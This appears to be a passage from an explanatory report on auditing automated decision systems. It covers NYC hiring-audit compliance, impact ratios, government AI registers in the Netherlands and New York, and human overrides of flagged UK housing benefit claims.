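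For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acting as job seekers checked 391 employers. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates, or about 5% and 3%. The students couldn't establish that any particular employer was breaking the law, so these figures don't show that 95% of them were.

Whether the law covers an employer depends on how much weight the employer gives the software. An employer is covered if it relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people's conclusions. Two employers can use the same product and have different duties because one says that its recruiters' opinions count for more. An employer that posts nothing may have no such software, may have decided that its human involvement puts it outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. *Null Compliance* uses the term "null compliance" for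 this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

A claim of human involvement can therefore prevent the audit that would test it. Fines also give employers little reason to post an audit. At $1,500 a day, one continuing violation would cost an employer at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit that used a posted audit as evidence could cost much more.

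This may also explain why nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio compares how often different groups pass. If 50% of men and 40% of women pass, the ratio is 0.8, and American regulators often treat anything lower as a warning sign. Employers with worse figures may have kept them private, so the systems in posted audits probably look better than average, while those in exposés probably look worse.

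Auditors could choose cases at random if they had a full public list of systems, but many governments lack one even for their own software. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that the Dutch auditors had counted 433 AI systems in central government. About half lacked a proper risk assessment, and only 5% were in the public register, so anyone who compared the register's descriptions with practice would have missed about 410 systems. New York's state auditors similarly criticized New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest list contained a record number of tools, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many are missing.

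### Where practice matched the claim

Some of the same audits found organizations doing what they were supposed to do. Several hiring software companies in the ICO audits gave recruiters a suggested grade for each part of an application. The companies reviewed a random sample of these grades to see how the software had arrived at them. They also monitored how many grades recruiters changed, and checked the changed grades for patterns in the software's mistakes. The random sample matters most because it can reveal errors that the recruiters missed.

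One of the three Dutch algorithms that met every requirement helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive. It makes some of its decisions automatically, so an organization can meet basic standards without having a person approve every case. The Netherlands Court of Audit also warned that switching an algorithm off has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

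There is evidence that British benefit officials did not simply agree with an automated system. The Department for Work and Pensions uses the system to flag housing benefit claims as potentially high risk, and officials then check them. Official figures reported by The Canary (2024) show that two-thirds of the claims flagged over three years were legitimate. A high override rate is easier to interpret than a low one, because officials who rubber-stamped every flag could not have produced it.

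The figures don't show how many bad claims the officials let through. The checks cost about £4.4 million without saving any money, and put thousands of households a month through unnecessary investigations. The Canary blames a faulty algorithm, although a flag that is right one time in three could still be useful if fraud and error are much rarer among all claims.
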